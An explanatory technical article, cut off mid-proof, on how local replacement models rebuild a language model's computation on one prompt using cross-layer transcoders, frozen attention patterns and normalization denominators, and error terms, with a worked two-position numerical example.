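# Local replacement models: rewriting a language model's computation on one prompt with transcoders, frozen attention and error nodes

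## What makes a transformer's computation hard to trace?

A local replacement model is a rewritten copy of a language model that is valid for only one prompt. On that prompt it gives exactly the same outputs as the original, but it computes them mostly with units that a person has some chance of understanding, and the direct effect of one unit on another is a single number. Researchers use it to trace which words in the prompt activated which units, and which of those units raised the score of the word the model produced. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced local replacement models as the basis for attribution graphs, which are maps of these effects.

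We need a rewritten copy of the model's computation because the original is hard to trace. The difficulty comes from a few specific parts of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, so this section briefly describes how a transformer works.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up each token in a table and gets back a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers known as the token's embedding. From then on every position in the text has its own running vector. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream, and stress that it does no processing of its own. Since layers only ever add to it, its content at any depth is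 a sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write out as

h_ℓ = h₀ + Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} (Attn_k + MLP_k)

Here h₀ is the embedding, and Attn_k and MLP_k are the outputs of the two components that make up layer k.

Attention is the component that moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head does two separable jobs. One is to settle how much each position takes from each earlier position. The head computes a "query" vector at the receiving position and a "key" vector at every candidate source, takes their dot products as scores, and passes the scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern, and the matrices behind them are the query-key or QK circuit. The other job is to determine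 what travels along the pattern. For that the head multiplies the source's residual stream by two further matrices, W_V and W_O, which together form the OV circuit (for output-value). If A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j, the head adds to position i the vector

Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

One of the small models that Elhage and colleagues analysed shows how the QK and OV circuits divide the work. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, kept " Ralph" whole after a space but split it into "R" and "alph" elsewhere. Some heads specialised in handling such splits. At a lone "R", the QK circuit put weight on an earlier " Ralph", and the OV circuit raised the score of "alph" as the next token.

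The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) handles one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies an activation function to each of the resulting numbers separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the residual stream:

MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The numbers in the middle are the neurons. A typical layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The simplest activation function σ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

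A layer normalizes the residual stream vector before reading it, which keeps the numbers in a workable range. The common version, layer normalization, subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by a measure of their spread (the normalization denominator), and then applies learned weights and a learned offset. At the end, an "unembedding" matrix turns the last residual stream vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A final softmax converts the logits into probabilities, but it doesn't complicate tracing, because tracing stops at the logits.

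### Why linear effects are easy to credit

An effect is linear when doubling the cause doubles the effect, and when two causes acting together produce the sum of what each produces alone. Suppose a unit late in the model reads the residual stream by taking its dot product with a weight vector w, and three earlier components wrote s₁, s₂ and s₃ into the stream. The reading is then w·s₁ + w·s₂ + w·s₃, where each term is one component's contribution. If the terms are 4, 1 and −2, the first component raised the reading by 4, the second raised it by 1, and the third lowered it by 2, for a total of 3.

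With a threshold after the reading, the unit might pass on only the amount above 5. If two sources contribute 3 each, the sum is 6 and the output is 1. Removing either source drops the output to zero, so by that test each source is responsible for the whole output, and the credits add up to twice the output. Credit can also be assigned using the slope of the function at the current point, but a slope describes small changes and can be badly wrong about large ones. The sum *before* the threshold still divides cleanly into 3 and 3.

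Much of a transformer is already linear: the additions to the residual stream, the OV circuits, the unembedding. Three operations are not.

Elhage and colleagues could rewrite attention-only models as sums of separate paths from input to output. They could not do the same for models with MLPs because of the MLP's activation function. With this function, how strongly an MLP's input affects its output depends on which neurons are active, and that changes from one input to the next.

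An attention head computes its attention pattern in two nonlinear steps. It first scores each pair of positions by taking the dot product of a query read from the residual stream at one position and a key read from the other, so doubling the residual vectors at both positions quadruples the score. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) expands this score into a sum over pairs of upstream units, which assigns credit to pairs rather than single units. The softmax then turns the scores into weights that sum to one, so any weight one position gains is lost by the others. Once the pattern is known, the rest of the head's computation is linear. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a model is run twice, with the attention patterns recorded on the first run and imposed on the second. In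 an attention-only model, ignoring normalization, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

Layer normalization is hard to trace because its denominator depends on the whole residual stream vector. Doubling that vector leaves the normalized result unchanged, while adding one large vector to it shrinks the share of every other source. The other steps are easy to trace, since subtracting the average is a fixed linear operation and the learned weights and offset fold into the adjacent matrices. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends the local replacement model to diffusion models, makes the same distinction by recomputing the average as the model runs and storing only the denominator as a constant.

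### Neurons, superposition and features

An obvious way to handle the activation function is to treat each neuron as a unit of the explanation. A neuron's input is a linear function of the residual stream, and its output feeds linearly into whatever comes next, so the nonlinearity is inside the unit. Credit is then traced only as far as the neuron's pre-activation, the sum computed before the activation function is applied.

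Tracing a transformer's computation through its neurons is hard because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A map made of such neurons may be accurate, but "neuron 83 raised neuron 212" explains little if neither neuron stands for anything specific.

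The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen in a network small enough to inspect, which was trained to compress 20 artificial features into 5 dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more than five, along directions that overlapped. The overlap makes one active feature look like faint activity in its neighbours, but the network still benefits from storing more features because rare features seldom appear together and the activation function can filter out faint signals.

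Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues point out, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive inputs, each with its own correct next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron is active for only one input and about 0.7 if it is active for two. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two inputs, even without superposition. Whatever the cause of polysemanticity, single neurons are often the wrong units to label when tracing a computation.

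Researchers currently disagree about how often neurons are polysemantic. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that neurons are polysemantic across their full range of activity, but are about as interpretable as learned features at their strongest activations. Learned features did much better on fine-grained concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, they picked the learned feature and the neuron that best detected the phrase, then checked the text on which each was most active. The learned feature was responding to the phrase 75.6% of the time, while the neuron almost never was. The earlier dismissal of neurons was therefore too sweeping, though neurons still fail to separate many concepts.

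The alternative unit is the feature. In this usage a feature is a direction in the model's activation space together with a number for how strongly it is present. A vector x is then approximately a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of directions,

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i d_i

where nearly all the weights f_i are zero on any given input. That last condition is sparsity. It keeps the list of active features short, and it is also what makes the decomposition possible at all, because without it there would be countless ways to write x in terms of more directions than x has dimensions. The hope is that each direction stands for one concept. Training does not guarantee it.

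### From autoencoder to transcoder

A sparse autoencoder finds such features by learning to reconstruct activation vectors using a large set of sparsely active units. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total activity of the units. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, and extracted between 512 and 131,072 features with each.

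An autoencoder gives a good inventory of the features present at one point in the model, but it doesn't show how they got there. Even with one autoencoder before an MLP and another after it, the whole MLP still lies between the two sets of features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains why this makes tracing difficult. A feature is typically a combination of a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so any connection measured through the MLP holds only for the input on which it was measured. For example, an experiment on one sentence might show that a "Polish surnames" feature before the MLP helped to activate some feature after it. The experiment would not show whether an English surname would have done the same, or whether the later feature stays inactive in other sentences with a Polish surname.

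A transcoder has the same architecture as a sparse autoencoder and a different target. It receives the *input* of an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's *output*. In the version that Dunefsky and colleagues trained,

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where z holds the feature activations and λ sets how hard training pushes towards sparsity. Put x in place of MLP(x) in the loss and the result is an autoencoder. An autoencoder decomposes an activation, then, while a transcoder imitates a computation, and the imitation can take the MLP's place in the model. Each feature reads on one side of the nonlinearity and writes on the other, so the path from feature to feature no longer passes through any neurons. The direct contribution of an earlier feature i to a later feature j at the same position becomes

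z_i × (d_i · e_j)

with d_i the direction that feature i writes and e_j the direction that feature j reads. (Normalization, which this formula leaves out, rescales the product.) The first factor depends on the prompt. The second is a fixed property of the weights, and it answers the question about surnames for every input at once, at least as far as the transcoder's own behaviour goes.

The transcoder also contains a ReLU, the kind of nonlinearity that made the MLP hard to trace. Ge and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because the ReLU now sits inside units with an interpretable meaning. Credit still has to stop at the sum before the threshold, as it did with neurons, but that sum now determines the activation of an interpretable unit.

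That answer depends on the quality of the features. Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 random transcoder features with 50 from an autoencoder and judged each one without knowing which kind it was. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. The sample is small and the judges had built the transcoders themselves, but the result suggests that switching from autoencoders to transcoders makes features little or no harder to interpret.

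After transcoders replace the MLPs, two nonlinearities remain, and the local replacement model holds both fixed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), which uses the method to look for planning in openly available Qwen-3 models, treats the attention patterns and normalization denominators as constants, set to their values on the prompt under study. The OV circuits still operate, so information still moves between positions, but only linearly. This extends the two-run thought experiment to a full transformer. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the resulting model can no longer explain why a head attended where it did.

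The transcoder only approximates the MLP, and its errors would compound from layer to layer. The fourth part of the construction is therefore an error term at every layer and position, equal to the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's output, which restores the original activations exactly when added back. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to later layers as well as their own, but the construction is otherwise the same. The only remaining nonlinearities are those that turn a feature's summed input into its activation. The replacement model is called local because its error terms, attention patterns and normalization denominators come from a single run on one prompt and would be wrong on any other.

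## How does a cross-layer transcoder stand in for the MLPs?

An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP, so replacing every MLP in a model takes one transcoder per layer. These are called per-layer transcoders (PLTs). A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a single network that imitates all the MLPs together. Its features are divided among the layers, and each one reads the residual stream at its own layer, as a PLT feature does. Unlike a PLT feature, it has a separate output vector for its own layer and for each later layer, so a feature that reads at layer 3 can contribute directly to the reconstructed MLP outputs at layer 3 and every later layer.

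### The encoder and the decoders

Ameisen and colleagues define the activations of the features at layer ℓ as

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ for one token position, and each row of the encoder matrix W_enc^ℓ is the direction that one feature reads. Multiplying W_enc^ℓ by x^ℓ gives each feature's preactivation. JumpReLU then sets most of these to zero. It leaves a preactivation unchanged if it is above a threshold θ and replaces it with zero otherwise, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of transcoders and autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models. Each feature has its own θ, learned in training.

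With a threshold of 0.5, JumpReLU sets a preactivation of 0.4 to 0 and leaves one of 0.6 unchanged. A plain ReLU could also ignore weak inputs if the encoder first subtracted 0.5, but this would shrink the 0.6 to 0.1. JumpReLU's threshold determines whether a feature is active without changing how active it is. However, the jump in output at the threshold makes training harder and makes the features sensitive to small errors.

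Other activation functions work nearly as well as JumpReLU. Researchers from five organisations, among them Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, reproduced Anthropic's work on small open models and published a joint report. Members of the group compared JumpReLU with plain ReLU and with TopK, which keeps only the K largest activations. JumpReLU gave the best CLTs on GPT-2 but needed more tuning, and all three were reasonable choices.

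The decoders turn activations back into MLP outputs. The CLT's reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ' ≤ ℓ} W_dec^(ℓ'→ℓ) a^ℓ'

where W_dec^(ℓ'→ℓ) holds the vectors that features at layer ℓ' write to layer ℓ. For layer 3 the sum has three terms:

ŷ³ = W_dec^(1→3) a¹ + W_dec^(2→3) a² + W_dec^(3→3) a³

A PLT would have only the last of these. The sum never includes features from later layers, so information still flows forwards only.

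### What the training rewards

Training minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the squared difference between the reconstruction and the true MLP output y^ℓ, added up over all L layers:

L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖²

This term includes the error at every layer, so a CLT can't achieve a low loss by matching only the model's final output. Activations in different layers can differ in size by orders of magnitude, so the layers with the largest outputs could dominate the sum. McDougall and colleagues therefore rescale each layer separately before training.

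The second term is the sparsity penalty:

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ · a_i^ℓ)

The inner sum runs over the features i at each layer, and the constants λ and c set how strong the penalty is and how quickly it levels off. Tanh is zero at zero, rises almost in proportion to its input at first, and flattens out at 1. A feature adds about 0.1λ to the penalty when the term in brackets is 0.1, 0.76λ when it is 1, and 0.995λ when it is 3, but never more than λ however active the feature becomes. The penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of clearly active features. The L1 penalty in the transcoders of Dunefsky and colleagues grows in proportion to activation, so training can always lower it by making a strong feature weaker, whereas doing so barely lowers the tanh penalty.

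The factor ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ is the length of feature i's output vectors concatenated into one vector. Without this factor, training could lower the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every output vector, which would not change the reconstruction.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model called 18L and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The largest CLT for 18L had 10 million features and was trained on about 3 billion tokens. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion. For both models, the training data were activations recorded while the model ran normally, so the CLT's encoder never received a residual stream altered by the CLT's own reconstructions.

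### Why one feature writes to many layers

Layers of a language model often write the same information to the residual stream that earlier layers already wrote. In many models the residual stream vector grows exponentially in length with depth, and Ameisen and colleagues saw the same growth in 18L. Because of normalization, information written once at a fixed size then has less and less effect, so layers have to keep writing it again at a larger size if it is needed later. One conjecture is that this fading is useful because it clears out old information without the model having to delete it.

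With PLTs, each of these rewrites needs its own feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which 18L should complete with "Denmark", the PLT version produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT reduced this path to features at layer 1 that wrote directly to the later layers.

The merging results from the sparsity penalty in the loss. When seven layers amplify a concept, a set of PLTs has seven active features for it at one token, which together add at most 7λ to the loss. A CLT can make all seven contributions with one feature, which adds at most λ. Training doesn't force features to write to many layers. In practice, some write mainly to one or a few layers, some write strongly all the way to the last layer, and most fall in between.

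Ameisen and colleagues measured the effect on attribution graphs by average path length, the typical number of steps from the prompt's tokens to the output. They took the absolute value of every direct effect in the graph and scaled the effects arriving at each unit to sum to one. The strength of a path is the product of the scaled effects along it, and stronger paths count for more in the average. On the capital-analogy prompt, the average was 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs, each with 10 million features. CLT paths were also shorter over a larger set of ordinary text.

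Shorter paths leave fewer steps to interpret. They also reduce the chance that a path breaks at a layer where the PLT has no feature for the concept. But the CLT may skip steps that the underlying model actually carries out.

The CLT showed a similar advantage on Gemma 3 1B, again on a single prompt. McDougall and colleagues drew attribution graphs for the prompt "The National Data Authority (N" and counted the features needed to account for a given share of the influence on the output. The CLT needed fewer than the single-layer transcoders did.

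### What cross-layer writing costs

A CLT and a set of PLTs with the same number of features have encoders of the same size, but the CLT has larger decoders. A PLT feature always has one output vector. In a model with L layers, a CLT feature has L output vectors if it is at the first layer and one if it is at the last, so the average is (L + 1)/2. Ameisen and colleagues give the ratio of decoder sizes as roughly half the number of layers. The number of features usually rises with the number of layers too, so the total size of a CLT's decoders grows with the square of the depth.

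CLTs quickly become impractical as models get deeper. In their study of planning, Hanna and Ameisen used PLTs with 163,840 features per layer on Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. The 14B model has 40 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions, so its PLT decoders hold about 34 billion parameters. The decoders of a CLT with the same number of features per layer would need about 688 billion, nearly fifty times as many as the model itself has. They note that CLTs are generally sparser at a given level of error, but take more compute to train and more memory to use.

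McDougall and colleagues released single-layer transcoders for all five sizes of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters, but released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest, at 270 million and 1 billion. The *circuit-tracer* library for building attribution graphs (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) supports both kinds. By default, it keeps the decoders on disk and loads them only when needed, because the transcoders are often much larger than the model itself.

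Computing time is a smaller obstacle, at least for small models. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. They estimated 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and three times as much text. In *CLT-Forge*, which describes an open-source library for training CLTs, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report training one with 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B. The run took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 chip-hours. Its recorded activations would have taken up about 20 terabytes, but compression reduced that to around 4.

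A fair comparison gives both designs the same budget, which allows the PLTs more features. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs then did better on some measures and about equally well on others, because CLTs need far fewer features to reach a given quality. Lindsey and colleagues also found that CLTs generally beat PLTs on GPT-2, even with the same number of parameters, although the PLTs were "not dramatically worse". A group that has the resources to train only PLTs loses some compactness but can still do useful work, as the Qwen-3 study shows.

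Lindsey and colleagues tried to get the benefits of a CLT with fewer parameters by using an "incremental" CLT, in which all features that write to a given layer share output vectors. It performed about as well as PLTs with the same number of parameters, and matched ordinary CLTs only when they added a direct linear connection from each MLP's input to its output. They were still investigating why this helped.

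### The replacement model

Researchers can replace a model's MLPs with a trained CLT to get the replacement model. At each layer, the CLT's features read the residual stream where the MLP would have read it, and the reconstruction ŷ^ℓ goes into the stream in place of the MLP's output. The rest of the model runs as before, with the attention heads computing their own patterns. The replacement model can run on any prompt, and nothing corrects the CLT's errors.

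Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that a replacement model should fully explain the original's behaviour on its own, which is a demanding test. The simplest check is whether it predicts the same next token. Ameisen and colleagues ran this check with their largest CLT for 18L on a varied set of text passages, and the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of them.

The 50% match rate was measured only on passages where 18L predicted the next token correctly and gave it a probability below 80%. The probability limit removes easy cases, such as the second half of a common name, which a poor imitation might also get right. The match rate could well be different on text chosen without these conditions, and would probably be higher if easy tokens are common. A match also concerns only the top token, so two models can agree on it and still give quite different probabilities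 to the other tokens.

The match rate rose with the size of the CLT and was higher than for PLTs with the same total number of features. On reconstruction error, sparsity and interpretability, CLTs did best, PLTs came second, and both did much better than a simple baseline that keeps the model's own neurons but sets weakly active ones to zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski, however, built a stronger neuron baseline for Qwen 3 models by keeping only the most active neurons and then training a matrix to correct the output.

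Goodfire, an interpretability company, got a similar result on GPT-2 Small, an open model with 12 layers. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes Goodfire's CLT, which has 589,824 features, was trained on 100 million tokens, and reached a token accuracy of 59%. This figure doesn't show that the CLT is better than Anthropic's, because GPT-2 Small is a different and shallower model, and accuracy depends heavily on the mix of easy and hard tokens in the test. In both cases, the uncorrected replacement model still got a large share of tokens wrong.

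### How accurate the reconstructions are

The reconstruction at each layer is more accurate than one might expect from a 50% match. For 18L, the largest CLT had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, averaged over the layers, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 features active per token. In both, fewer than one feature in 100,000 was active on any token.

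If the percentages are in squared units, as the training loss is, these errors are larger than they look. An error of 11.5% would mean that the missing part is roughly a third as long as the vector the CLT was trained to match, since √0.115 ≈ 0.34. For Haiku, it would be nearly half as long. Haiku's CLT had three times as many features as 18L's and used more of them per token, but its error was still nearly twice as large, so the more capable model seems to be much harder to imitate.

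As the CLT got larger, its error fell in both 18L and Haiku. The number of active features stayed about the same in 18L and fell in Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues also had language models score how interpretable the features were, and larger CLTs scored better.

The reconstruction errors of CLTs for open models are closer to Haiku's than to 18L's. Draye and colleagues report that their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B leave about 20% to 30% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. Their Llama CLT had fewer than 100 active features per token from a third of the way through training. Goodfire's CLT for GPT-2 Small had 79 active features. Draye and colleagues also report a "replacement score" of about 0.8, which is the share of influence in an attribution graph that doesn't come from reconstruction errors. It doesn't measure how often the replacement model picks the right token.

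### Why small errors grow

An error in one layer of the replacement model matters mainly because it enters the residual stream, which every later layer takes as input.

If the reconstruction at the first layer is slightly off, the attention heads in the next layer compute their queries and keys from slightly wrong vectors, so they may move information from the wrong positions. The CLT's features also read wrong vectors, and JumpReLU can turn a small change in a feature's preactivation into a large change in its activation. If a feature has a threshold of 0.5 and the error lowers its preactivation from 0.51 to 0.49, its activation drops from 0.51 to zero. Because the feature writes to many layers, its contribution is then missing from all of them. The second layer also adds a reconstruction error that it would have made even with perfect inputs.

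The size of the accumulated error depends on how each layer changes the errors it receives. Suppose each of 17 layers adds one unit of error and all the errors point the same way. If the layers pass on earlier errors unchanged, the total at the end is 17 units. If each layer enlarges the error it receives by 10%, the total is about 40, and if each shrinks it by 10%, the total is about 8. Real errors point in many directions and partly cancel, so the actual growth has to be measured.

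A CLT is likely to be less accurate in the replacement model because all its training inputs came from normal runs of the underlying model. From the second replaced layer onwards, it receives distorted inputs of a kind that was not in its training data. The original MLP might damp a slight distortion in its input, but the CLT had no examples of this to learn from. Its 11.5% error on normal inputs puts no limit on its error on distorted ones.

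Writing across layers may offer some protection against the buildup of errors, since a feature in an early layer reads a relatively clean residual stream and can write to a late layer without passing through the layers in between. Ameisen and colleagues found some support for this when they deliberately perturbed error-corrected versions of both designs. After several layers, discrepancies built up slightly faster with the largest PLTs than with CLTs, which they suggest may be because the CLT's paths are shorter.

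One remedy is to train the transcoders while they are all in place, so that each adjusts to the others' errors. Lindsey and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, using PLTs with an added linear connection from input to output. They measured the gap between GPT-2's predictions and those of the version with transcoders using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Extra training with all the transcoders in place and no correction cut the divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, while the unexplained variance barely changed, from 0.226 to 0.23. So this training can bring the two models' outputs closer together without reconstructing any single layer better.

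However, the attribution graphs did not improve, and the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Lindsey and colleagues dropped the approach, though they thought a different weighting of the two goals might work better. Draye and colleagues tried training for the replacement score directly and got unstable, noisy results. For now, most CLTs are trained to reconstruct each layer's output, in the hope that this will also produce good attribution graphs.

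The linear connections reduce reconstruction error in both GPT-2 and Gemma 3, but lower error does not always come with a better graph. In Gemma 3 1B, the connections also made the graph more compact on the one prompt that McDougall and colleagues plotted, but in GPT-2 they generally lowered the replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the connections carry errors from earlier layers forward along with everything else.

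An attribution graph of the uncorrected replacement model would therefore be of limited use. On half of the test passages for 18L, it would show how the replacement model arrived at a different word from the original model's. For a single prompt, researchers can avoid this by adding the error terms, which cancel each layer's error before it reaches the next layer.

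## How is the local replacement model built for one prompt?

To build a local replacement model, researchers run the underlying model once on the prompt, measure the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's output at each layer and token position, and assemble a new forward pass (the layer-by-layer computation from tokens to logits). Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), but the same steps work with per-layer transcoders.

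### Recording one run

The underlying model first processes the prompt as usual, and the software saves four kinds of numbers along the way.

| Saved quantity | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| MLP inputs | one vector per layer and position | computing the CLT's features |
| MLP outputs | one vector per layer and position | computing the errors |
| Attention patterns | one weight per head for each pair of positions | replacing the query-key computation |
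| Normalization denominators | one number per position, each time the model normalizes | replacing the measure of spread |

A typical layer normalizes the residual stream twice, once before attention and once before the MLP, and the model normalizes it again before the unembedding. A 40-layer model of this kind therefore has 81 normalization denominators per position.

The saved MLP input must come from the same point in the layer as the inputs the transcoder was trained on. For instance, the Qwen-3 transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used take the vector after normalization as input, so they would give the wrong activations on the raw residual stream.

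These records are small next to the model. For a 20-token prompt on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, the MLP outputs are 800 vectors of 5,120 numbers each, or about 4 million numbers. The attention patterns can take up more space on long prompts, because doubling the prompt's length roughly quadruples the number of token pairs.

### Computing the errors

The saved MLP inputs now go into the CLT, which computes the feature activations and a reconstruction of each MLP output. If y^ℓ_p is the true MLP output at layer ℓ and position p, and ŷ^ℓ_p is the reconstruction, the error is

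e^ℓ_p = y^ℓ_p − ŷ^ℓ_p

The error term is a vector with as many entries as the residual stream has dimensions. It must be the MLP's true output minus the reconstruction, so that adding it to the reconstruction restores the true output. Hanna and Ameisen describe it this way when they build the local replacement model, but they reverse the subtraction when they list the nodes of the graph.

Every input to the CLT in this step comes from the underlying model's run, so each error measures how far off the CLT's output is at one layer when given the correct residual stream. If the inputs came from the uncorrected replacement model, the error would also include distortions from earlier layers.

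Many transcoders add a fixed vector, the decoder bias, to every reconstruction. *DifFRACT* counts this vector as part of the reconstruction, so the error contains only what the transcoder failed to capture. Moving the bias into the error term would leave the model's outputs unchanged but make the size of the error a less useful measure of the transcoder's quality.

### Assembling the new forward pass

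The new forward pass begins with the same token embeddings as the underlying model. Here r^ℓ_p is the residual stream at position p as it enters layer ℓ, and x^ℓ_p is the stream after that layer's attention, which the MLP and the CLT read. Each layer does three things in order.

x^ℓ_p = r^ℓ_p + Σ_h Σ_q A^(ℓ,h)_pq W_O^h W_V^h (r^ℓ_q / s^ℓ_q)

a^ℓ_p = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ_p)

r^(ℓ+1)_p = x^ℓ_p + Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^(k→ℓ) a^k_p + e^ℓ_p

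For each head h, the first line adds up what position p receives through attention from every position q up to and including p, using the saved attention weights A and the saved denominators s. The second line computes the features, and the third adds their outputs and the error to the stream. For brevity, the formulas leave out the normalization's subtraction of the average and its learned weights and offsets. They also leave out any normalization before the encoder, which would use a saved denominator in the same way.

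Only A, s and e are constants from the recorded run. The forward pass computes everything else from whatever residual stream it receives:

- The OV matrices still move information between positions, in the proportions that the saved patterns set.
- The residual connections still carry each position's vector from layer to layer.
- The encoders still compute preactivations, and the thresholds still determine which features are active.
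- The decoders still write to the current layer and to later ones.
- The unembedding still turns the final residual stream into logits.

The local replacement model has no queries, keys, softmax or original MLP neurons. If a researcher adds a vector to the residual stream at some position, the OV matrices carry its effect to later positions, but the attention patterns stay fixed. Features can still change, and Ameisen and colleagues point out that the added vector can activate features that were inactive in the recorded run.

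The local replacement model can also be described as one very large neural network that spans all the tokens of the prompt. Its units are the active features at every position, and the error terms act like biases, the fixed numbers that an ordinary network adds to a unit's input. For the research model 18L, whose CLT has about 88 active features per token, a 10-token prompt gives a network of roughly 880 features. It also has 170 error vectors, one per token for each of the 17 layers (out of 18) that have an MLP.

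### A two-position example

A model with a one-number residual stream and no normalization is small enough to work through by hand. The prompt has two tokens, with embeddings 2 at position 1 and 1 at position 2. Layer 1 has only an MLP, and layer 2 has one attention head and an MLP. The unembedding multiplies by 1, so the logit we want to explain equals the final value of the residual stream at position 2.

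In the underlying model, the layer-1 MLP adds 3 at position 1 and 0 at position 2. The residual stream is now 5 at position 1 and 1 at position 2. In layer 2, position 2 gives an attention weight of 0.6 to position 1 and 0.4 to itself, and the OV circuit multiplies by 0.5. Position 2 therefore receives

0.5 × (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1) = 1.7

which raises its residual stream from 1 to 2.7. The layer-2 MLP adds 2.0, and the logit is 4.7.

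The transcoder has one feature at each layer. Feature f, at layer 1, has an encoder weight of 1, a threshold of 1.5 and a decoder weight of 1.4. At position 1 its preactivation is 2, which is above the threshold, so its activation is 2 and it writes 2.8. The true output was 3, so the error is 0.2. At position 2 its preactivation is 1, so f is inactive and writes 0. The true output there was also 0, so the error is 0.

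Feature g, at layer 2, has an encoder weight of 1, a threshold of 1 and a decoder weight of 0.7. At position 2 its input is 2.7, so its output is 0.7 × 2.7 = 1.89. The true output was 2.0, so the error is 0.11.

In this example, each feature writes only to its own layer. Adding a decoder for layer 2 to f would not change the logit, because a feature writes only at the position where it is active, and f is active only at position 1.

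The next table compares the underlying model with the local replacement model and with a version that has the same frozen attention weights but no error nodes.

| | Underlying model | Local replacement model | Same, without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 after layer 1 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 2.8 + 0.2 = 5 | 2 + 2.8 = 4.8 |
| Attention output at position 2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.64 |
| Position 2 before the layer-2 MLP | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.64 |
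| Added at layer 2 | 2.0 | 1.89 + 0.11 = 2.0 | 1.848 |
| Logit | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.488 |

Leaving out the errors lowers the logit by 0.212. Of this, 0.11 is the missing layer-2 error. The rest comes from the 0.2 missing at position 1. Attention multiplies that shortfall by 0.6 and the OV circuit multiplies it by 0.5, so position 2 receives 0.06 less. The 0.06 lowers the logit directly through the residual connection. It also lowers the activation of g by 0.06, which takes away another 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.042. The three parts add up:

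0.11 + 0.06 + 0.042 = 0.212

Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from a miss at a different layer and position. The gap could be larger or smaller in the uncorrected replacement model, because its attention head would compute new weights from 4.8 instead of 5.

The example also shows why the errors have to come from the underlying model's run. If the layer-2 error were measured in the version without errors, where g reads 2.64 and writes 1.848, it would be 2.0 − 1.848 = 0.152. But with the layer-1 error added, g reads 2.7 again and writes 1.89, so adding 0.152 would give a logit of 4.742. This is 0.042 too high because the layer-2 error corrects for the layer-1 miss a second time.

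### Why the match is exact

The match holds for a model of any size, by induction over layers. Suppose that at the start of layer ℓ, the local replacement model has the same residual stream as the underlying model at every position. Suppose also that its features at all earlier layers have the activations that the CLT computed from the recorded run. Layer ℓ then runs as follows.

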